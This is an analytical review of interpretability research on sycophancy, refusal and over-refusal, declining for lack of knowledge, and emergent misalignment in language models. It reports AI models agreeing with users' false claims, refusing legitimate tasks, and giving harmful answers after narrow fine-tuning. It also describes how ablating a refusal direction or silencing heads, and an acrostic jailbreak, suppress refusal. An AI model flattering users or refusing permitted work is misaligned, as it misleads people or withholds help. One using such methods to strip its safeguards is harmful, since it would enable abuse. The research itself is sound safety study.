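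A bigger weakness is that the score does not show whether later layers use a head's output. Pandey patched heads one at a time in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the effects correlated with the scores at only 0.41 to 0.61. When Pandey ranked heads by exact patching instead, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but the original scores gave a shared fraction of 66% in that model, compared with 20% from exact patching. A list of shared heads based on those scores alone would therefore be unreliable.

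Path patching provides better evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey measured the effect of 275 connections on each task, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.993, although a few very strong connections can dominate a correlation. In Phi-4, connections from the shared heads restored 90–102% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, while connections from other heads restored almost nothing. These results suggest that the same connections carry the effect in both tasks.

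The study also tested lying on instruction in seven models, where 25–74% of the top heads for lying were also top heads for sycophancy. The lying prompt called the model a dishonest assistant and told it which false answer to assert, while the honest prompt asked for a truthful answer without supplying one. Heads that respond to the word "dishonest" or to a supplied answer could therefore rank highly. The test measures the capability to mislead, since the experimenter chose the lie.

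### What silencing the shared heads does

When Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The paper concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

But if the model depended on the same heads for both tasks, silencing them should have damaged both. The model apparently has another way to judge statements, so the heads may contribute to that task without being necessary for it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also held steady, but at 50%, the level expected from guessing, so this is no evidence that the model kept its knowledge.

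The table shows how zeroing changed the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The matched heads are random ones whose output matrices have the same norm.

| Model | Shared heads zeroed | Matched heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |

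In Mistral-7B, the shared heads had only a slightly larger effect than the matched ones. In Qwen3-8B, the effect reversed, and agreement with false claims fell by 61 percentage points from a starting rate of 100%. Qwen3-8B also scored 50% on true-or-false statements, so it may have been answering "yes" to almost anything, and silencing the heads may have disrupted that tendency.

Tests of necessity that replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros also failed in the largest models. In Mistral-7B, copying clean activations into the shared heads restored 19% of the gap, and averaging their outputs removed 13%. In Llama-3.1-70B, copying restored 13%, but averaging had an effect of −5%, slightly in the wrong direction. The rate of agreement rose by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of random heads.

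Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy. The 57 shared heads make up about 1% of the model's heads, so others may compensate through self-repair. This is plausible for Llama-3.1-70B, but redundancy alone should produce an effect near zero, not the −20% measured in Llama-3.3-70B. The paper also suggests that agreement could hardly change in Llama-3.3-70B because it started at only 3.5%. But the intervention was supposed to raise agreement, and the low starting point left plenty of room for that.

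In that model, removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 27 points. This is good evidence that the direction affects agreement, but any component might have written to it. Zeroing the shared heads also had a large effect, but it removes whatever they write on every prompt, true or false. The evidence at 70 billion parameters therefore supports a causal role for the direction and a partial one for the heads, but does not show that the model depends on those heads.

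### A control that changes the letter without an opinion

Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it four-choice science questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option. In their example, the model picks (D), helium, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

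These runs differ both in whether the prompt contains an opinion and in which letter the model outputs. A head that only writes the chosen letter would therefore have a large patching effect even if it had nothing to do with the user.

The researchers therefore added a third run without an opinion, in which they swapped the labels of helium and hydrogen. The model again changed its answer from (D) to (B), this time correctly, because (B) now meant helium. Components that matter in both comparisons probably help to produce the answer, while those that matter only when the user states an opinion probably process that opinion.

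They copied the residual stream at the final token from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Patch from the plain run into | Where it starts to restore the original letter | What the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| The label-swapped run | Layer 17, abruptly | The model retrieves its answer from here onwards |
| The run with an opinion | About layer 12 | The opinion has reached the final token |

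The opinion therefore reaches the final token about five layers before the answer does. Chen and colleagues call the first step "opinion registration" and the second "answer retrieval". The order was the same in the other two models. Retrieval began at layer 18 in Mistral and layer 28 in Gemma.

The researchers then patched individual heads. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effects in the two comparisons were strongly correlated (r = 0.85), as expected of heads that produce the answer. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, because some heads, which they call opinion heads, had an effect only when there was an opinion.

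The researchers selected questions on which Llama gave sycophantic answers, so the starting rate was 100%. Restoring the four strongest opinion heads to their plain-run outputs cut it to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads, and restoring ten left rates of 18.6% and 23.0%.

Zeroing the heads also raised accuracy when the prompt included an opinion. In Llama, zeroing a single head raised accuracy on these prompts by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6. The largest gains from zeroing one head were 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. These figures do not show how zeroing affects answers to questions where the model had resisted the user.

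To test whether opinion heads only copy the letter that the user mentioned, Chen and colleagues had the user describe the preferred option without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten strongest heads in Llama were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten with free-form trivia questions, and when the user stated the opinion only after the model's first answer.

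A further test suggests that these heads point to the user's preferred option instead of storing its content. The researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. This made the first question's wrong answer much more likely when the output came from answer-retrieval heads. The effect was about a fifth as large for opinion heads, as expected if their output is a pointer, because the option it points to is missing from the new prompt.

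### Why silencing heads can have opposite effects

Pandey compared false opinions with true ones, so a head that represents the user's opinion is active in both cases. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. They suggest that the heads in the earlier study probably reflect truthfulness, not opinion, because of the contrast it used.

An invented example shows how both results could hold. Suppose opinion heads add 2 to the score for agreeing whenever the user states an opinion, and error heads subtract 3 when the opinion is false. A false opinion scores −1, and the model disagrees. Silencing only the error heads raises the score to +2, so the model agrees. Silencing only the opinion heads lowers the score from −1 to −3.

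In Pandey's comparison, the opinion heads contribute 2 on both sides and cancel out, so only the error heads show a difference. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, both groups change, but restoring the error heads to their no-opinion state would make agreement more likely. Their scores would therefore be negative, and they would not appear in a list of the heads with the largest positive effects.

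A third possibility is that Pandey's heads write the answer itself. Models that mostly resist false claims answer "no" to them and "yes" to true ones, and in the other task they answer "false" and "true". A head that writes a general "no" would therefore rank highly on both tasks without detecting any error. In Gemma, the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other, which fits this explanation. However, silencing the heads did not harm true-or-false accuracy, so the model can at least answer "false" without them.

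An experiment could test these explanations in Gemma-2-9B-it, which both studies used, by running both searches on the same questions with exact patching and then silencing each set of heads on the same prompts. If error heads and opinion heads are separate groups, the searches should find different heads, and silencing the two sets should have opposite effects. If the searches find mostly the same heads, the contradiction more likely comes from the prompt format, since one study used yes-or-no questions and the other used questions with four options.

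The experiment would also need an equivalent of a label swap for the yes-or-no task. Changing "Am I correct?" to "Am I wrong?" makes "yes" the right reply to a false claim. The vector a head writes should stay much the same under both wordings if the head signals an error, but reverse if the head promotes the answer "no".

### Whether the model registers the error

Pandey asserts in the paper's title that models detect a false claim and agree anyway. Some of the evidence comes from probes trained to separate wrong from right user opinions, which could also separate false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.83–0.85 in three models and 0.61 in the smallest. When a user states a claim, the models therefore contain information about whether it is false, in a form that partly carries over between tasks.

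To show that the model agrees despite this information, one would have to find the signal on the prompts where it agrees. The head scores don't isolate these prompts, because they average over all false claims, 72% of which the intact Gemma-2-2B rejected. Without a user's opinion, the model judged only 69% of statements correctly, so it probably accepted some false claims because it didn't recognise them as false.

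Pandey does separate sycophantic replies from the rest in another analysis, using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token scores as though that layer were the last. For each layer, Pandey measured the support for the answer the model eventually gave, then subtracted the average for sycophantic replies from the average for the others. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer. But the peak could also come from unusually strong support for the honest replies in the middle layers, without the model switching answers in the sycophantic ones. Llama-3.1-70B had no such peak.

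Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. On questions the model could answer on its own, when the prompt included the user's opinion, no option stood out before layer 17, and then the user's wrong answer rose sharply. The correct answer did not take the lead first. This suggests that the opinion biases the search for an answer instead of replacing one the model has already found. However, the logit lens detects only information that is nearly ready for output, so an error signal might exist in another form.

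A more direct test would use claims that the model rejects when they are presented on their own but accepts when a user asserts them. If a probe trained on other data still classified those claims as false while the model was agreeing, that would be good evidence for Pandey's interpretation.

### What survives training

Pandey compared two rounds of post-training on the same base weights, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of heads shared by the two tasks fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and 27 points in Llama 3.3. Pandey concludes that training weakened the route to agreement but left the error signal in place.

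The overlap is between two tasks within one model, so it does not show that both versions use the same heads. Even with the direction removed, the newer model agreed with only about 30% of false claims, fewer than the intact older model did, so other changes in post-training must explain part of the improvement.

Pandey also ran a controlled experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The 1,000 training pairs rewarded Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B for correcting wrong opinions and for accepting right ones, so the models could not succeed by always disagreeing. A sham version used the same prompts, with the preferred replies picked at random.

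| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy before training | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe AUROC before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe AUROC after training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe AUROC after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy fell sharply, but the probe's transfer from opinions to statements stayed within the study's preset margin of 0.05. Information about falsehood therefore survived, though the model may no longer use it. The result is weaker in Gemma, where the probe was poor from the start. The method also trained only small additions to two matrices in each attention layer, so it may have had little ability to remove the signal.

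If the signal remains and only the route to agreement weakens, a new kind of prompt might restore the behaviour. Pandey raises this as a possible source of fragility but doesn't test it.

Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, more than twice the 0.051 of the same heads in the base model. The effect of the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen the influence of a stated opinion mostly through opinion heads that the base model already had.

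### Doubt without an opinion

Users can also push back without proposing an answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stated opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama stayed the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27. Several of the newly important heads carried the model's original correct answer after the challenge. The researchers think these heads suppress that answer so that another can replace it. They could not test this in Gemma-2-9B because it rarely changed its answer when challenged this way, leaving only 12 usable examples.

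In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of pressure in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how often the models changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one after the user expressed doubt. They trained probes to distinguish replies that changed the correct answer from replies that kept it, then steered the models against the probes' directions.

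| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models. In Llama, a random direction accounted for 9 points of the 27-point drop in sycophancy, so only about two thirds of the drop seems specific to the probe's direction. In Gemma, a residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream did not reduce sycophancy. The examples of giving in often contained an apology, so some of the probes' accuracy may reflect the wording of the reply.

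Genadi and colleagues found that the attention heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology. Only 32% of the top 32 heads were also among those for a "truthful" direction from earlier work. Steering along that direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from changing correct answers. They concluded that truthfulness and resistance to pressure are related but distinct.

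Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format, but the pushback experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests another explanation. Users in Genadi and colleagues' study expressed doubt without proposing an answer, while Pandey's users proposed one, and models' responses to these two kinds of pressure seem to depend largely on different heads. An atlas should therefore have separate entries for agreeing with a stated opinion and for giving in to doubt.

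### Different motives, mostly the same heads

Different styles of sycophancy don't necessarily need separate entries. *Gotta Catch them all* gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations and told it to play a person who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, a probe could identify the role perfectly from the model's activations. Another language model, which saw only the replies and had two additional, non-sycophantic roles to choose from, was right 57.8% of the time.

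The roles nevertheless relied mostly on the same heads. The study ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and found 26 that mattered more to the warm role than to the other two, but none specific to seeking approval or avoiding conflict. Even the 26 are weak evidence of a separate circuit, because ablating the most important of them together caused less than 5% of the disruption caused by removing the whole layer's output.

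Directions in the residual stream had a similar limitation. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking role to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that role's effect, but doing the same for the conflict-avoiding role reproduced only 40%. Removing such directions while the model was playing a role had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer. The directions can therefore induce at least some of these styles but aren't needed to maintain them.

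Each role had its own instructions in the prompt, which could explain the perfect separation. The study therefore also used situations that invited one kind of agreement without assigning a role, and new probes still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. These situations also differed in wording, so the probes may have detected the kind of situation rather than a motive for agreeing.

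## Refusing and declining to answer

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in many chat models. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction suppresses refusal, and adding it makes refusal more likely.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the experiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the direction from layer 11, scaled it to length one, and removed it from the residual stream at every token:

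$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $h$ is an activation and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction. The model refused 68% of harmful requests before the change and 20% after it. It refused no harmless requests in either case.

Later work suggests that describing refusal as one direction is a simplification. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues described it as a cone of several directions. The same year, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so subtracting their average activations may mix the two signals.

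The experiment also doesn't show where the direction comes from, since any earlier component could have written it. An atlas entry for refusal has to identify the components that did.

### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for these components in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 51 pairs of equal-length prompts that differ in a key word, such as requests to explain how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items.

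They first searched for detection heads, which attend more to the key word when it is harmful. Each head's score is

$$D_h = \text{average of } \left(A_h^{\text{harmful}} - A_h^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

where $A_h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the last token of the prompt to the key word. They then searched for refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction while the model is composing its refusal:

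$$c_h = \text{average of } \left(o_h \cdot d\right)$$

Here $o_h$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of the reply, and $d$ is the refusal direction at that layer. Chu and colleagues also applied the second score to single MLP neurons and called the highest-scoring ones safety neurons. The detection heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and the refusal heads act later.

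Neither score involves an intervention, and attention weights are a poor guide to causal importance. The researchers therefore set the outputs of the detection heads to zero and measured how much the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. This amount dropped sharply, and dropped even more when they silenced the safety neurons instead. Silencing equal numbers of random components had little effect.

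They then used activation patching, running the harmful prompt with the detection heads' outputs from the neutral prompt, and vice versa. The table shows how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution each swap accounted for.

| Model | Neutral outputs copied into the harmful run | Harmful outputs copied into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
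| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

This design rules out the possibility that the two groups of heads merely respond to the same earlier signal. For example, an early MLP block might respond to the word "bomb" and feed both groups separately. Both would then respond to harmful prompts, even if the detection heads had no influence on the refusal heads. The swap leaves that block and everything else before the detection heads unchanged, so if the block alone drove the refusal heads, swapping the detection heads' outputs would not affect them. In five of the six models, the swap had a clear effect on the refusal heads in both directions.

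The ablation result already counted against a shared cause, although Chu and colleagues say that ablation alone could not have excluded one. If the detection heads had no influence on the refusal heads, silencing the detection heads should have had no effect. The swap strengthens the case because it uses values that the model actually produces. It also shows that the detection heads' output can raise the refusal signal on a harmless prompt, which zeroing cannot show. The effect may still pass through other components, including the safety neurons, and only path patching could show whether there is a direct connection.

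The first column is a noising test and the second a denoising test. In the five models with a clear effect, denoising had 1.3 to 3.1 times the effect of noising. Redundant routes would produce this pattern, as happens when either of two heads is enough on its own. Llama-3-8B may rely on such routes almost entirely. Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses the detection heads. They also note that its refusal heads differed much less between harmful and neutral prompts to begin with.

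The researchers tested whether the heads in three models respond specifically to harm. In Qwen3-4B, the detection heads' signal was 0.276 on harmful requests, 0.082 on safe requests written to look harmful, and 0.019 on school maths problems. The refusal heads were less selective in Llama-2-7B, with a signal of 0.235 on harmful requests, 0.145 on harmful-looking safe ones and 0.148 on plainly neutral ones. Yet in a separate test, Llama-2-7B refused 69% of 1,000 harmful-looking safe requests, even though the heads' average signal was no higher on this kind of request than on neutral ones. Other components may produce these mistaken refusals, or the signal may appear later than the prompt's last token, which is where the researchers measured it.

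The swap measures an internal signal, so it does not show whether the model stopped refusing. Chu and colleagues tested behaviour separately, using harmful requests with added strings of tokens optimised to break refusal. When they silenced the top 1% of the components they had identified, safe replies fell from 75% to 2% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama-2-7B. In Guanaco-7B, safe replies rose from 3% to 9%. They did not compare these results with the effect of silencing random components. They also silenced all three groups of components together, so the drop in Llama-3-8B is compatible with the weak link between its detection and refusal heads.

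### Why one head rarely changes the decision

Maskey and colleagues patched single heads and found little effect on refusal. They mainly studied over-refusal, where a model refuses a legitimate task because the text looks dangerous. For example, a model may refuse to say whether a violent sentence is positive or negative in tone. They took a head's output at the last token of a prompt that the model answered, copied it into the run on a prompt that it refused, and checked whether the model now answered.

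Patching any one of the three strongest heads, in layers 29 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, changed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. Patching any of 15 heads changed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers infer that refusal is distributed over many components, and they caution that the experiment does not identify a circuit. With only ten harmful requests, a head that could reverse a quarter of such refusals would still reverse none about 6% of the time.

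The two studies' results may be compatible, because Chu and colleagues measured a continuous signal, while Maskey and colleagues counted only complete changes of decision. For example, the logit difference between refusing and complying might be +4 on a refused prompt and −4 on an answered one. If swapping a group of heads closed 35% of this gap, the difference would fall from 4 to 1.2, and the model would still refuse. Swapping a single head that closed 3% would lower it only to 3.76. A pathway with effects as large as those Chu and colleagues measured could therefore exist without any patch reversing a refusal.

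The size of the unit also matters, because Chu and colleagues swapped a whole group of heads at once. Maskey and colleagues did change many decisions by intervening on a larger unit, the residual stream. Steering it at layer 30 alone cut over-refusals from 55% to about 18%. However, the stream at that layer contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so this does not show that layer 30 computes the decision.

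Position could also explain part of the difference. A patch at the last token of the prompt leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, and the model can attend to them again as it writes. A refusal can also begin partway through a reply, where a readout of the first token would miss it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a trick that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out a dangerous word from the first letters of harmless words. The model began to give the forbidden instructions and refused only after it had finished a sentence. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to features that favour grammatical and consistent text.

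The choice of model may matter as much as any of these. Maskey and colleagues copied activations from answered prompts into refused ones in Llama-3.1-8B. Chu and colleagues' closest test was a noising experiment in the previous release, Llama-3-8B, where the effect was only 0.7%. The two studies' results are therefore most alike where their models and methods are most similar.

Refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals can also differ in how well a single direction captures them. Maskey and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each type of task, then measured how much of the set a single direction could capture. In Llama-3.1-8B, it captured 80% for harmful-request refusals but only 47% for over-refusals. Accordingly, removing the general refusal direction reduced harmful-request refusals by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by 30. The difference in capture was much smaller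 in two other models, with 79% for harmful-request refusals and 75% for over-refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, and 74% and 67% in Gemma-3-4B. Whether over-refusal needs a separate atlas entry may therefore depend on the model.

Researchers could compare the two directly by running both experiments in Llama-3.1-8B. For both kinds of refusal, they could swap one detection head, then larger and larger groups, and judge the complete replies. If refusal is distributed, the share of reversed decisions should stay near zero for small groups and rise as the groups grow.

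### How post-training changes the circuit

Developers teach models to refuse during post-training, and the training method may affect which components produce refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three methods on the same three base models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. A reasoning version of this method adds written reasoning about whether each request is safe. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to favour one reply over another in each pair.

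The researchers patched the resulting models with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In the table, positive numbers mark components that support refusal, and negative numbers mark components that work against it.

| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 of layer 30 has the largest effect (−0.33) | The layer 31 MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects are spread over several MLP blocks |
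| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components support refusal to a similar degree | The layer 39 MLP opposes refusal (−0.44), and the layer 37 MLP supports it (+0.25) | Much the same as supervised fine-tuning |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks support refusal | The layer 31 MLP opposes refusal (−0.36) | The layer 32 MLP has the largest effect (+0.48) |

Head 25 worked against refusal in all three versions of Llama, but its effect shrank to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. A refusal entry for "Llama-3.1-8B" would therefore be incomplete without the training method.

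The search probably favoured late components. The researchers first patched the whole residual stream at each layer, then examined components only in the five layers with the largest effects. Patching the stream near the end of a model nearly always has a large effect, so the search could easily have missed detection heads like those Chu and colleagues found in early and middle layers.

Some of the differences between methods may also come from the measurements. Two of the reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had to remove it to score the reply. ORPO used 11,179 training prompts instead of 20,000 because it needs a rejected reply for each one. When the researchers resampled the test prompts in Gemma, the ranking of components was stable for the reasoning version (correlation 0.93) but not for supervised fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). This instability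 is expected if many components have similar effects, but a list of the "top" components in those two versions therefore has little value.

The supervised and ORPO versions of Gemma both spread refusal evenly over the tested components, but the supervised version gave harmful replies to 44% of adversarial requests, compared with 3% for the ORPO version. The distribution of patching effects alone would not have predicted this difference.

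The layers with the largest patching effects were also not the best places to intervene. In the reasoning version of Gemma, adding the refusal direction in layers 22–26, where it was strongest relative to the size of the activations, reduced harmful replies by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it in the five layers with the largest patching effects, most of them later, reduced harmful replies by only 5.8 points. This may be because the model assesses the request in the middle layers and mostly acts on the result in the late ones. However, a change in an earlier layer also passes through more of the network, so the comparison does not prove there are two stages.

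### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning can fail to refuse harmful requests even though their activations seem to reflect the danger. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from last-layer activations and applied it at each token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off, then fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no drop.

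To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran each head's output at those closing tokens through the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed the prediction away from refusal. Silencing 3% of all heads, chosen by their probe scores, reduced harmful replies to below 10%. Before this, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful replies to about 32% of direct harmful requests.

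The ablation is good evidence that these heads affect the output, but less clear evidence that the model had been about to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to everyday ones, so it could have learned to recognise harmful topics. A high score during the reasoning would then show only that the model represents the request as dangerous, not that it has decided to refuse. Training the probe on harmful requests alone, some refused and some answered, would help separate the two.

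The head scores also measure only direct effects on the final layer. Yin and colleagues list self-repair as another limitation and warn that changing a head may disturb unrelated abilities. In their tests on generated text, they silenced only 1% or 3% of heads because silencing more could make the output break down.

### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline to answer because it lacks the information. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this kind of refusal seems to work in the opposite way to refusing a harmful request. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, and found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit the "can't answer" features and the model answers.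 An unfamiliar name, such as "Michael Batkin", doesn't activate the known-entity features strongly enough to do this, so the model responds that it lacks the information.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features in Claude. When they activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Michael Batkin plays chess. The inhibition is therefore enough to make Claude fabricate an answer when it would otherwise decline to give one.

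Anthropic proposes that the same thing sometimes happens without intervention. If a name is familiar to the model but the model has little other information about the person, the known-entity features can still switch off the default. The model then produces a plausible answer without the facts to support it. On this account, some hallucinations begin with a failure to detect missing information, before the model selects any particular false claim. This is unlikely to explain all hallucinations, since the NeuroCogMap study found two different internal patterns among them in Gemma2-2B.

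Activation patching between a question about Jordan and the same question about Batkin would probably miss whatever activates the default, because that is likely to be the same in both prompts. An attribution graph does not depend on comparing two prompts, so it can include this source.

For harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues report a general "harmful requests" feature that forms during fine-tuning. Refusing a harmful request and declining to answer for lack of knowledge may still share the later components that produce phrases such as "I can't". A metric that counts those phrases would not distinguish the two behaviours, and an intervention on shared components could make the model more likely to help with harmful requests and to invent facts. Patching component activations from one kind of prompt into the other would test whether the components are shared.

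The evidence for the default pathway comes from selected cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes that show only a small part of the model's computation. Because the graphs describe an imperfect replacement model, the most important evidence is how interventions change Claude's own output. Those interventions show that the mechanism exists and can cause hallucination, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

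## Emergent misalignment and evaluation awareness

A few logits are enough to score a patch for refusal, which often begins with a stock phrase, or for agreement with a false claim, which can come down to "Yes" or "No". Emergent misalignment and evaluation awareness have no such tokens. A model with emergent misalignment may praise a dictator in one answer and recommend a crime in the next, and a model can treat a prompt as a test without writing the word "test". To search for the components behind either behaviour, researchers first need a direction in the model's activations that tracks it. They can then measure which heads shift the residual stream in that direction.

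### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to a broader set of 48. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. The apparent intent behind them also seems to matter.

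Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Anna Soligo and colleagues calculated a misalignment direction for each of several models trained on different datasets. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They could also use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

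*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests that this common structure exists before the fine-tuning. In this single-author preprint, the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model received identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations occupied much the same small subspace in four unrelated domains. Adding this subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

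Removing the subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Removing the original subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The subspace may therefore matter more for forming the behaviour than for expressing it, though removal after training may just be a weaker intervention. Removal during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, so the experiment does not separate the effect on broad misalignment from the effect on this narrow task.

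*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that all such fine-tunes converge. Turner's three datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives bad advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. In a Qwen model, the directions for the original medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

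The difference also affected interventions. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The comparison did not include removing a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

Li and colleagues explain the behaviour as ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure overstates how well distance predicts answers to single prompts, because they grouped up to 20 prompts together and chose the best layer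 for each model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also supports this explanation, reporting that narrow fine-tuning moves activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in broadly similar directions.

They also argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona, because a system prompt telling a model to be evil produced almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). But the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the evil prompt and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation, so the argument is weaker than the average suggests. The evidence about data format is better, so an atlas entry for emergent misalignment should record the format and content of the training data.

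### Tracing towards a direction

In *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a direction to trace how models play fictional characters. They found three broad steps: the model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. A character tends to drift when its signal is present but too weak to overcome the model's usual assistant style.

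Muhammad Haseeb and Muhammad Tahir, of Lahore University of Management Sciences, adapted this kind of tracing to emergent misalignment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. Their procedure copies activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model:

1. Give the fine-tuned model 50 prompts, each with a ready-made misaligned reply and an aligned one. Average its activations over the tokens of each reply, and subtract the aligned average from the misaligned one. This gives a direction $v$ for each layer.
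2. Choose a layer where fine-tuning moves the residual stream clearly towards $v$.
3. Run the base model on a prompt, replacing one head's output at every token with the fine-tuned model's output.
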